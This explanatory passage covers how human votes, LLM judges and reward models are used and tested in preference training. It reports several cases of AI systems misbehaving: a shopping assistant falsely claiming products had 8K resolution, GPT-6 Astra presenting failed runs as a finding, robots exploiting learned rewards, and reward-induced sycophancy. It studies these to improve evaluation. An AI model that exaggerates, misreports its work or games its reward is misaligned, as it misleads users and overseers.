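Chatbot Arena, the website that supplied preference data for one of the experiments in the previous section, collects votes from the public. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or calls a tie. The operators, later called LMArena and now Arena, use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into scores on a scale like the one for chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

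The scores estimate how often visitors prefer a model's answers on first reading. They don't measure whether the answers are right, and they reflect only people who chose to visit the site. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes separate rankings, introduced in November 2025, for expert-level prompts and for fields such as medicine and law. These rankings select votes by prompt rather than by voter, so a vote in the medical ranking could come from someone like the man with the sore back, who doesn't know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin.

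Frick, Li and colleagues (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024) used the site to test whether reward models that predict votes well also produce models that win votes. They had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine popular reward models scored the answers, and the team trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's choices. Over six days, visitors cast 12,190 votes on the models' answers. Based on these votes, the best copy was rated 1216 and the original model 1178, so the copy should win about 55% of contests between them. Four of the nine copies were rated slightly below the original, though the margins of error overlapped.

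The best predictor of a copy's score was the share of earlier individual votes that its reward model had predicted correctly, with a correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model reproduced the overall ranking of 20 existing models barely predicted the score. This supports the earlier point that a ranking can be right even when many individual labels are wrong, and suggests that training depends on the individual labels. With only nine models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures, so the correlation they found for the best one is probably too high.

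Reward models' ability to pick correct answers over incorrect ones predicted votes less well. Frick and colleagues point out that people don't always prefer correct answers. A developer who chooses a reward model for its accuracy on votes therefore gets one that is good at winning votes but may be less accurate on facts.

Votes also depend on presentation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, and Arena's operators have developed adjustments for style as well. The usual way to do this is to add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

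P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + c·(L_A − L_B))))

L is the length of an answer, and c is the effect of length, which the operators estimate from the votes. Suppose model A wins 60% of its contests with B, which corresponds to a difference of 0.41 inside the brackets. If A's answers are 100 words longer and c is 0.3 per 100 words, length accounts for 0.3 of that difference and 0.11 remains. A would win about 53% of contests if both models wrote answers of the same length.

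Whether the adjusted score is better depends on what it is meant to measure. If A's answers are longer because they include a warning about bleeding, the adjustment removes credit that A deserves. The adjustment also covers only features that somebody has thought to measure, and the effects of those features vary. In August 2025 LMArena noticed that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and it stopped adjusting its search ranking for style while it investigated. When Frick and colleagues compared their reward models with style-adjusted scores, accuracy on votes predicted the scores slightly less well than before, but accuracy on factual questions predicted them equally well. Some of what the reward models had learned to predict was probably style.

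### Choosing the version that wins

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, that differed from the version it released. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to people. They also added the public version to the site.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The site allowed developers to test several variants and publish only the score of the one they released. The paper acknowledges that some of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

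The highest of several scores tends to be too high, even if all the variants are equally good. If each score has a standard error of 11 points, roughly the precision in one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, the highest score will on average be about 6 points too high among two identical models, 17 among ten and 22 among 27. To check this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

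Arena replied that the margins of error for the two copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the best score is exploiting noise. Arena had a stronger case on the size of the effect. In the summary of their simulation, Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for ten variants, but in the main text they give about 50 points for twenty. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead means winning about 52% of contests. Arena also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could use it.

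New votes correct for luck, but variants that won because they are better at pleasing voters will keep winning. LMArena calls it "a positive thing" when testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, and that is true if those preferences are the target. Choosing among 27 variants by votes is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, and if the target is accuracy, it can lead to over-optimisation in the same way. Singh and colleagues found a possible sign of this when they trained a model on more data from the site. Its win rate on prompts typical of the site rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that a language model had judged that test, so it doesn't show how people would have voted.

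Since September 2025, the site has labelled an anonymously tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, states that all developers may test several anonymous variants and receive the results privately. Arena doesn't require them to publish every variant's score, which was the critics' first recommendation. Readers of the ranking therefore can't tell whether a model was a developer's only entry or the best of thirty. Developers' newest models still appear there, and Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra among the additions in late 2026.

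### Before and after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured people's approval before and after they learned how a decision had turned out. The team trained two shopping assistants from the same small Llama model, using feedback from a larger language model that played the customer. The simulated customer gave feedback on one assistant straight after the conversation, and on the other after seeing a simulation of what happened following the purchase.

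Two hundred people then each used one of the two assistants. The researchers gave each person a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants could ask the assistant about that feature and about prices. They decided whether to buy, then rated the assistant from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

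Liang and colleagues also scored how good each decision was. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $800 when $600 would have been enough scored 0.75.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before | Rating after | Value of decision | Rate of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
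| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants received similar immediate ratings, but people who used the first would have done better on average to buy nothing. Their immediate ratings had no significant correlation with the value of their decisions. Another model that the team had trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when none of those on offer did.

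A rating that a customer gives straight after a conversation depends partly on what they expect to happen, and an assistant can raise those expectations by exaggerating. Exaggeration no longer helps if the customer gives the rating once the outcome is known. The same is true with a simulated outcome, as long as the simulation ignores the assistant's claims. Even if the simulation is inaccurate, the assistant can't improve its rating by misleading the customer about the product.

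The participants' decisions were much simpler than most real ones. They shopped for things the researchers had told them to want, and found out almost at once whether they had succeeded. A language model supplied the training feedback, so the study also doesn't show that real customers' immediate ratings would have taught the assistant to mislead people as badly.

Waiting for the outcome helps less when harm is rare or hard to notice. If the man with the sore back takes ibuprofen for a few days and has no bleeding, he will probably still approve of the answer that told him it was safe. Ratings based on outcomes can also penalise good advice that happened to turn out badly. To judge such advice, a developer would need many outcomes or a pharmacist who already knows the risk.

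Ratings from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, suggest that users' later approval depends on whether they notice a problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

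Users' approval was well below average when there were signs that they had already acted on the model's judgement or advice in ways that went against their own values. In a separate sample, some users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had written for them, and one said "it wasn't me". But approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory. Most of them continued to hold the belief, so they had no reason to complain.

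The ratings were low partly because Sharma and colleagues often looked for expressions of regret when identifying these cases. Users also choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Even the most common type of severe case, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. Still, the results make it hard to defend thumbs-up ratings as evidence that advice was good for the user.

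Using a model can also change the person who judges it, which makes later judgements harder to interpret. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some of the models used information about the participant. Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close people felt the model to be. Someone's opinion on the fifth day may therefore differ from their opinion on the first even if the model's advice is no better or worse. Asking again later is more informative when the developer also has a measure that doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Liang and colleagues, for example, checked whether the television people bought had the resolution they needed.

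## Language models as stand-in evaluators

People's judgements take days or weeks to collect, and experts' judgements are also scarce. A language model can replace these raters using little time or computing power. In Jha's analysis of crowd workers and experts, each of three language-model judges made 5,000 comparisons in about two hours or less on a single workstation. Developers use such judges both to supply the training signal and to test the finished model. In both cases they rely on the further assumption that the language model's verdicts match those of the people it replaces.

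### Setting up a judge

The simplest method is to give a language model a question, one or more answers and some instructions, and ask for a verdict in a fixed format. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) broke the evaluation into smaller steps in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They had four models answer 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, using only the ten passages supplied with each question. In half the cases they left out the passage that contained the answer, so the model should have declined to answer.

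A judge model then labelled each of the 2,400 answers. It first checked whether the answer attempted the question. If so, it checked in separate steps whether the passages supported the answer, whether the answer agreed with an expert's reference answer, and whether it left out an essential condition or exception. A fixed rule turned the labels into preferences. When the passages contained the answer, the rule ranked two answers by the first label on which they differed, so a supported answer beat an unsupported one even if it was less complete. The preferences therefore reflect the researchers' priorities, which the model only applies.

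A developer can also get a preference from a model without asking for a verdict, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to each answer. The usual score is the sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or parts of words). If every token has a probability of 0.5, an answer of 10 tokens scores −6.9 and one of 20 tokens scores −13.9, so the shorter answer scores higher regardless of its content. Dividing by the number of tokens gives both a score of −0.69. Most of the models that Franzone and colleagues tested on a general benchmark favoured shorter answers, whereas human raters often favour longer ones.

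To make a language model imitate a particular person, researchers add a description of that person to the model's instructions. The description may include the person's age, occupation, values and earlier statements about how an AI system should behave.

To justify using either kind of stand-in, developers usually collect some human labels, check how often the model gives the same ones, and rely on the model alone if agreement is high enough. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calls this practice ad hoc. Developers rarely justify the number of labels they check, and a judge can agree with people while responding to something different in the answers. A single agreement figure can also hide large variations. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which chance-corrected agreement between experts and a language model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities.

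### Agreement along a chain

Suppose a developer has shown that a judge agrees with raters on 80% of two-way choices, and knows from earlier work that raters agree with experts on 80%. The judge's rate of agreement with experts could still fall anywhere in a wide range, and need not be close to 80%.

Take 100 choices. The raters depart from the experts on 20 of them, and the judge departs from the raters on 20. With only two options, a judge that departs from the raters where they are wrong must land on the experts' answer. If k of the judge's 20 departures fall on the raters' 20 mistakes, the judge matches the experts on 60 + 2k choices:

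| Judge's departures that fall on raters' mistakes | Choices on which judge and experts agree |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| 4, as expected if the two are independent | 68 |
| All 20 | 100 |

More generally, if the two rates of agreement are a and b, agreement between the judge and the experts can be anywhere from |a + b − 1| to 1 − |a − b|. If departures are independent, it is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

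When a and b are both 0.8, the judge matches the experts on 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, or 68%, of choices. Each further link lowers the agreement. A reward model that matches the judge on 80% of choices, with errors that are again independent, would match the experts on 61%.

Higher agreement with raters can even make a judge worse. A judge that copied the raters perfectly would match the experts on 80% of choices, while one that departed from the raters only to correct their mistakes would match the experts every time. In the warfarin example, a judge that accounts for the interaction with ibuprofen would be right to disagree with untrained raters, while one that picks the friendly answer would agree with them and be wrong. The developer can tell which kind of judge it has only by comparing the judge with experts on the same answers.

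### Which people the judge follows

Jha made that comparison using MultiPref, the dataset in which both crowd workers and experts had judged each pair of answers. Three openly available models each judged 2,500 pairs on the same five-point scale as the people, seeing every pair in both orders. The table's agreement figures cover only pairs on which the model's verdict was the same in both orders.

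| Judge | Verdict reversed when answers swapped places | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 44.6% | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.5% | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 23.7% | 43.2% | 46.9% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd workers, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. When Jha included every pair and averaged the two orders, the differences fell to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the margin of error around the difference reached zero. The direction of the difference was the same for all three judges and by both methods, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the size. Developers who report that a judge agrees with humans should at least specify which group of humans they mean.

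Nobody knows why the judges lean towards the crowd workers' judgements. Jha first suspected random noise in the labels, but if that were the cause, the most consistent judge should have shown the largest difference, and it showed the smallest. Developers may also have trained these models on crowd workers' preferences, but Jha could not test this without knowing what data they had used. If they did, a judge's agreement with crowd workers is partly a result of its own training and is weaker evidence that it can recognise a good answer.

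The order of the answers mattered much more than the choice of human group. The first judge reversed its verdict on nearly half the pairs when the answers changed places. Randomising the order prevents this from favouring one model on average, but individual verdicts remain unreliable. Jha recommends always testing both orders, which doubles the number of judgements and shows which verdicts to distrust.

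The format of the verdict also made a difference. Jha had one judge rate 500 pairs twice with the same instructions, first inside a short piece of structured text and then as a bare digit. The two ratings matched on only 47.2% of pairs. Exact matches are less likely on a five-point scale than in a two-way choice, but the changes were not random, since 146 verdicts moved from the first answer in the pair to the second and only 3 moved the other way. When Jha supplied the structured text in advance and let the model fill in just the digit, it reproduced 94.6% of the original ratings, so the surrounding text had caused most of the change. An agreement figure measured with one format may not apply to the same model with another.

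### Playing a particular person

Kirk and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o could imitate individuals by repeating their experiment on personalised chatbots with GPT-4o in place of the participants. For each person, they gave GPT-4o the demographic details, values and wishes that person had supplied for the original PRISM dataset. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations with the four models and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations on the same broad subject before ranking the models.

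Overall, the simulated raters ranked the models almost exactly as people did. Kirk and colleagues estimated each model's popularity from people's rankings and again from the simulated ones, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99 and 0.98. The simulated raters that held their own conversations put all four models in the same order as people did. Those that read people's conversations swapped the top two, which were also close in people's rankings.

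But a correlation across four models is a weak test. The models people preferred also gave longer first answers on average, and the simulated raters, like people, preferred longer answers. Ranking the models by length alone would have put the two trained models first, the generic model third and the prompted model last, as people did.

Individual rankings matched far less well. Kirk and colleagues measured the match with Kendall's tau. For four models, which form six pairs, tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by six. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give 0 on average. Two rankings that agree on five pairs and differ on one have a tau of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

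| Rankings compared with a person's own | Kendall's tau | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The person's scores out of 100, turned into a ranking | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Simulated rater that read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Simulated rater that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.22 means the rankings agree on 61% of pairs, and 0.57 means about 79%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simulated raters, because people gave their scores and rankings in the same sitting and would probably have been less consistent if they had returned after a week. A person who held a second set of conversations might also have ranked the models differently, which matters especially for the third figure. Even so, a simulated rater that picks a person's favourite 40% of the time can't replace that person in a test of personalisation.

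The order of the models explains part of the gap. People ranked the model in first position best 24.1% of the time and the one in last position best 28.6% of the time. Simulated raters that read people's conversations favoured the first position, with figures of 33.8% and 15.0%. For those that held their own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so this bias largely cancelled out in the overall ranking, but it distorted many individual rankings.

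The simulated raters shared some of people's habits. Longer, more specific and more sycophantic answers raised a model's chance of coming first by about as much with simulated raters as with people. A developer who replaced people with these raters would therefore still reward flattery.

The simulated raters' conversations were much less realistic. Simulated raters tended to raise general policy debates, such as remote work or a universal basic income, while only people brought up subjects like abortion, immigration to the UK or very recent news. People also differed from one another far more than their simulated versions did, especially when discussing their emotional wellbeing. On a ten-point scale for how natural the messages were, with their typing errors and half-sentences, people averaged 7.3 and simulated raters 2.3. For sycophancy towards the chatbot, people averaged 1.2 and simulated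 raters 3.4.

These differences changed how the chatbots behaved. When a person became more flattering, the chatbot tended to do the same in its next message, and the person in turn responded to that, but the chatbot tended to become less so after a simulated rater's flattery increased. A developer who used simulated raters to test whether long conversations lead to mutual flattery could therefore miss the effect.

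GPT-4o is an old model, and describing someone in a prompt is the most basic way to have a model imitate them. Kirk and colleagues point to newer methods that train a model on people's actual behaviour, and present their results as a test of a common approach rather than the best possible one. For anyone who still uses it, they recommend randomising the order of the models, starting some conversations from current news and matching the style of real messages.

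### Judges that agree with each other

When human labels are scarce, developers often check one model judge against others. Franzone and colleagues had four models label all the legal answers independently, and rebuilt the preferences from each set of labels. Of the preferences derived from the main judge's labels, 91.7% stayed the same under the other judges' labels and 1.2% reversed, so the main judge's labels were not peculiar to one model. The task also made agreement easier, because the judges had a reference answer for correctness, and where the necessary passage was missing they only had to notice whether an answer declined the question.

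Agreement of this kind doesn't show how often the judges are right. If two judges agree on 92% of two-way choices, are equally accurate, and make mistakes independently, each is right about 96% of the time, since 0.96² + 0.04² is roughly 0.92. If they instead make the same mistake on 30% of the choices, and each makes a separate mistake on another 4%, they still agree on 92%, but each is right only 66% of the time. Language models trained on similar text can easily make the same mistakes. In a legal dispute, for instance, they might all miss the same exception if the reference answer did not mention it. Only lawyers' labels on a sample of the answers would distinguish the two cases.

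Models also tend to favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce this self-preference, and could make it worse. A strong model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better, so researchers need an independent measure of quality to show bias.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. A model's score is the share of the criteria for an employee's work that its output meets (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The experts who grade the output are also its users, so their grading measures the target preference directly. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra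 both averaged 65%.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including newer versions of both. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that scored highest on its index of benchmark results.

This result shows that a good benchmark score can be weak evidence of ability at work that requires judgement. It does not directly measure error by language-model judges, because benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, as Hong and colleagues note, so the index and the work tasks may reward different abilities. In the October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with too low an output limit, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A judge that read only the finished write-up might well have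 credited it with a discovery.

### Correcting a judge with expert labels

Instead of looking for a judge without bias, a developer can measure the bias and subtract it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the simplest version of this method, known as prediction-powered inference:

corrected average = judge's average − judge's average error on a labelled sample

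Suppose a judge labels 80% of 2,000 medical answers safe and the rest unsafe. Pharmacists label another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and the judge labels those too. The judge labels 24 answers safe that the pharmacists label unsafe, and 4 unsafe that they label safe. On this sample, it overstates the share of safe answers by (24 − 4)/200, or 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the 2,000 answers is 70%.

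The corrected figure is right on average however bad the judge is, but its precision depends on the judge. Its variance is

p(1 − p)/n + (e − d²)/m

where p is the share that the judge calls safe, n is the number of answers with only the judge's verdict, m is the number with labels, e is the share of labelled answers on which the judge is wrong, and d is its average error. Here that is 0.8 × 0.2/2,000 + (0.14 − 0.01)/200 = 0.00073, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 5.3 points. The three ways to estimate the share of safe answers compare as follows:

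| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | 1.8 points |
| Pharmacists' 200 labels alone | 70% | 6.4 points |
| Judge, corrected with the 200 labels | 70% | 5.3 points |

The judge alone gives the most precise estimate, but that estimate is wrong. Collecting more of its verdicts would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate around 80%. Without a judge, the pharmacists would need to label roughly 288 answers to match the precision of the corrected estimate, about 88 more than they need with it.

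With a worse judge, this simple correction can give a wider margin than the labels alone. If the judge were wrong on 25% of the labelled answers instead of 14%, with the same average error, the margin would be 7.0 points. Kim's more flexible method first estimates how well the judge's ratings predict the experts' and weights them accordingly, so a useless judge neither narrows nor widens the margin.

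Kim also calculated how many labels a judge can save. Let n* be the number of expert labels a study would need without a judge, and R² the square of the correlation between the experts' ratings and those predicted from the judge's. With n expert labels and N ratings by the judge, the study has the same precision when

1/n* = 1/N + (1/n − 1/N)(1 − R²)

If a study would need 200 expert ratings without the judge (n* = 200), and the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variance in the experts' ratings (R² = 0.70), then adding 2,000 ratings by the judge reduces the number of expert ratings needed to 65. Unlimited ratings by the judge would reduce it only to n*(1 − R²), which is 60. Reducing it much further requires a better judge.

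An R² of 0.70 is a demanding standard because it requires a correlation of 0.84. The judge in the example above agreed with the pharmacists on 86% of answers, but the correlation was only 0.65 and R² about 0.43. Simple agreement makes the judge look better because most of the answers were safe. With this judge, the pharmacists would still have to provide at least 57% of the labels they would need without it.

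Developers can reduce the number of expert labels they need a little further by having experts label more of the kinds of answer on which the judge is least reliable. In one of Kim's examples, the judge has an R² of 0.8 on half of 1,000 answers and 0.3 on the other half. The best plan needs 33 expert labels from the first half and 61 from the second, while a poor plan needs 195 in total for the same precision. But compared with spreading labels evenly, the saving was at most 12.9% in the cases Kim examined, and barely 2% when the judge's reliability differed only moderately between kinds of answer. All these plans require an estimate of R² from an earlier study, and a developer who overestimates it will collect too few labels.

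The same approach works for more complicated measures. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search results, where people judge single documents but the developer wants a score for the whole list. The paper tests the method on a public benchmark and in a live product. *LUCID* (2026) applies the approach to steps in a model's reasoning, with experts checking a sample for soundness, to estimate how soundness varies with other features of the steps rather than its average.

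Correcting an average doesn't correct the individual verdicts. The developer in the example learns that about 70% of the answers are safe, but not which of the judge's approvals were mistakes, so the correction doesn't help decide whether to show a particular answer to a patient. The result also depends on the standard used by whoever supplied the labels. If crowd workers had labelled the 200 answers, the method would have estimated the share of answers that crowd workers consider safe.

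A correction for a judge's error on one model may be wrong for another, so each model needs its own labelled sample. Suppose a judge scores a model from its own family at 80% and a rival at 75%, but overrates the first by 10 points and the second by 2. The corrected scores are 70% and 73%, which puts the rival ahead. A developer who measured the judge's error on only one model and subtracted it from both scores would keep the wrong order.

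Training a model on a language model judge's verdicts can teach it to produce exactly what the judge overrates. *CogEvol* (2026) reports this problem in a family of models that write interactive teaching pages. The reward combined fixed rules with a model's verdicts, and training produced educational games that looked convincing but could not be played. The team then changed the reward so that a program opened each page and tried the controls. On games, the earlier version scored 18.8 out of 100 by this test, and the released version scored 57.6. Human testers found that the share of unusable pages fell from 25% to 10%.

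## Testing whether the model learned the preference or what raters reward

A program can check whether a game is playable, but not whether most chatbot answers are good, so a developer who sees a high approval rate has to work out how the model earned it. There are at least three explanations:

- The model learned the target preference.
- It learned features that usually accompany approval, such as a confident tone.
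- It behaves well only in conditions like those of the test.

Models that learned different things from raters' judgements behave differently in cases that nobody has tested. A model that learned to sound confident may tell a man on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe. A model that behaves well only in test-like conditions may warn him against it in the developer's test, but not when he asks halfway through a long chat about his holiday.

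### How much an approval is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should shift belief between two explanations:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the result if the model learned the target) / (probability of the result if it learned the accompanying features)

Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have learned the target or the features that accompany it. Suppose also that raters approve of an answer with probability 0.95 if the model learned the target and 0.90 if it learned the accompanying features. One approval then raises the probability that it learned the target from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

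A question on which sound and convincing advice differ is much more informative, provided that a pharmacist marks the answer. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely at first, and the model would answer well with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.3 under the second. A good answer then raises the probability of the first explanation from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%, and a bad answer lowers it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5%.

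About 20 independent approvals would together shift belief as much as one good answer to the harder question. But this estimate depends on a small difference between two probabilities that nobody knows precisely. If the confident-sounding model actually gets approval 97% of the time, each approval is slight evidence against the target explanation.

### Changing the conditions

A reward model can rely on something that merely accompanies what raters care about, which researchers call causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in three simulated robot tasks. A program used a known reward function to compare examples of behaviour, and they trained a reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons. They tested the reward model on comparisons it had not seen, then used its scores to train a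 robot.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The robots had learned from the reward model. It scored them higher than robots trained on the true reward (277 versus 124 on the feeding task).

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a lower value for the spoon's position relative to the mouth, when it should have favoured a shorter distance. If the mouth is at 0, a spoon 10 cm in front of it is at +10 and a spoon 10 cm behind it is at −10. As long as the spoon stays in front, the lower number is also the shorter distance, so both rules favour the same position in every comparison. Behind the mouth the rules differ,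 and the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

Even a large test of similar examples could hardly have revealed this mistake, but a few examples with the spoon behind the head would have.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was slightly correlated with success in the training data, and a spinning arm moves so fast that a small reward for speed added up. Hiding irrelevant inputs, such as joint speed, greatly improved this robot's performance. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the robot needed.

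Leaving out a relevant input also hurt performance. When the reward model received no information about the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A robot with the same limited inputs succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward.

Tien and colleagues also found that some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on comparisons led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. These were small networks learning from a fixed set of examples, and collecting new comparisons during training might have corrected some of the errors. But the results are a good reason not to choose a reward model by its accuracy alone.

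A policy can also learn the wrong thing from a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right. A system can learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin, and its score will be the same either way until somebody moves the coin. A similar test for a chatbot could use questions whose best answer is short, blunt or unwelcome.

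### Changing one feature of an answer

If a tester changes one feature of an answer and keeps the rest the same, any change in the reward model's score must come from that feature. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) prepared for such a test by measuring which features were associated with high scores. It used Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 pairs of answers and versions of an open reward model from before and after training on those pairs.

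GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text for 19 features. Two were the targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoilers", such as eloquence and a positive tone, which the reward model might have picked up by accident. The team then estimated how much each feature added to the score when the others stayed the same. Harmless texts scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore moved the reward model towards its targets, although the model still rewarded style.

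In 26% of pairs, the reward model still preferred the answer that the human had rejected, even after training. Many of these disagreements may be due to errors in the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of all pairs. Where it did see one, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model matched that label, but on only 34% of those where neither did. The labels alone don't show whether the models were correcting the raters or shared a bias.

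Revel and colleagues then had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone with the same meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive the text sounded had a significant effect. If the preferred answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the other one rose by 13%, which would turn a 10% chance into about 11%. The effect is small, but training could still exploit it.

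In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) made more controlled changes and tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. For school maths problems, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, then with the same correct answer padded to nearly three times the length. A reward model that responds to correctness should pick the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones penalised them, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

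The team also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, because a direct correct answer is more useful than a hesitant one, but it is hard to defend a penalty so large that a direct wrong answer is preferred to a hedged correct one.

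To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly by itself, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favored the user's suggestion on 24 to 63% of these questions. Without this filter, some of the agreement might have been reasonable deference on questions the model couldn't answer correctly by itself.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured the same tendency using 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each prompt. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. On those prompts, training would push a policy towards agreement.

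Written principles don't necessarily prevent sycophancy from being rewarded. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma judged answers by the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. Researchers then fitted a reward model made of readable criteria to Gemma's judgements, and the weight on sycophancy was positive. Because they could see the weight, they could replace it with a penalty. This made models less likely to change their assessment of a text depending on whether the user had said they liked it.

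Most reward models have no such readable weights, so Fein and colleagues looked for each bias in the model's internal activity. Inside a reward model, each answer becomes a long list of numbers, h. The team averaged these lists over hedged answers and subtracted the average over direct ones, which gave a direction p that they scaled to a length of 1. They then removed the part of h that lies along p:

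h′ = h − (p · h)p

For example, in two dimensions, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). The reward model then computes its score from h′, which no longer contains the signal along p.

This reduced the biases related to length, hedging and answer order, and average accuracy on the benchmark fell by less than a percentage point. It did not work for sycophancy, because the team could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other problem. The reward models' internal signal for agreement seems to overlap with signals that help them identify good answers.

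Correcting one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training a policy to exploit either length or sycophancy increases both. A developer who removes the reward for length should therefore repeat the other tests.

All these tests show what a reward model would encourage, but not how much of it a policy learns. To test this, a tester can make the same changes to a user's prompt and see how the policy's answers change.

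### Inspecting the reward model

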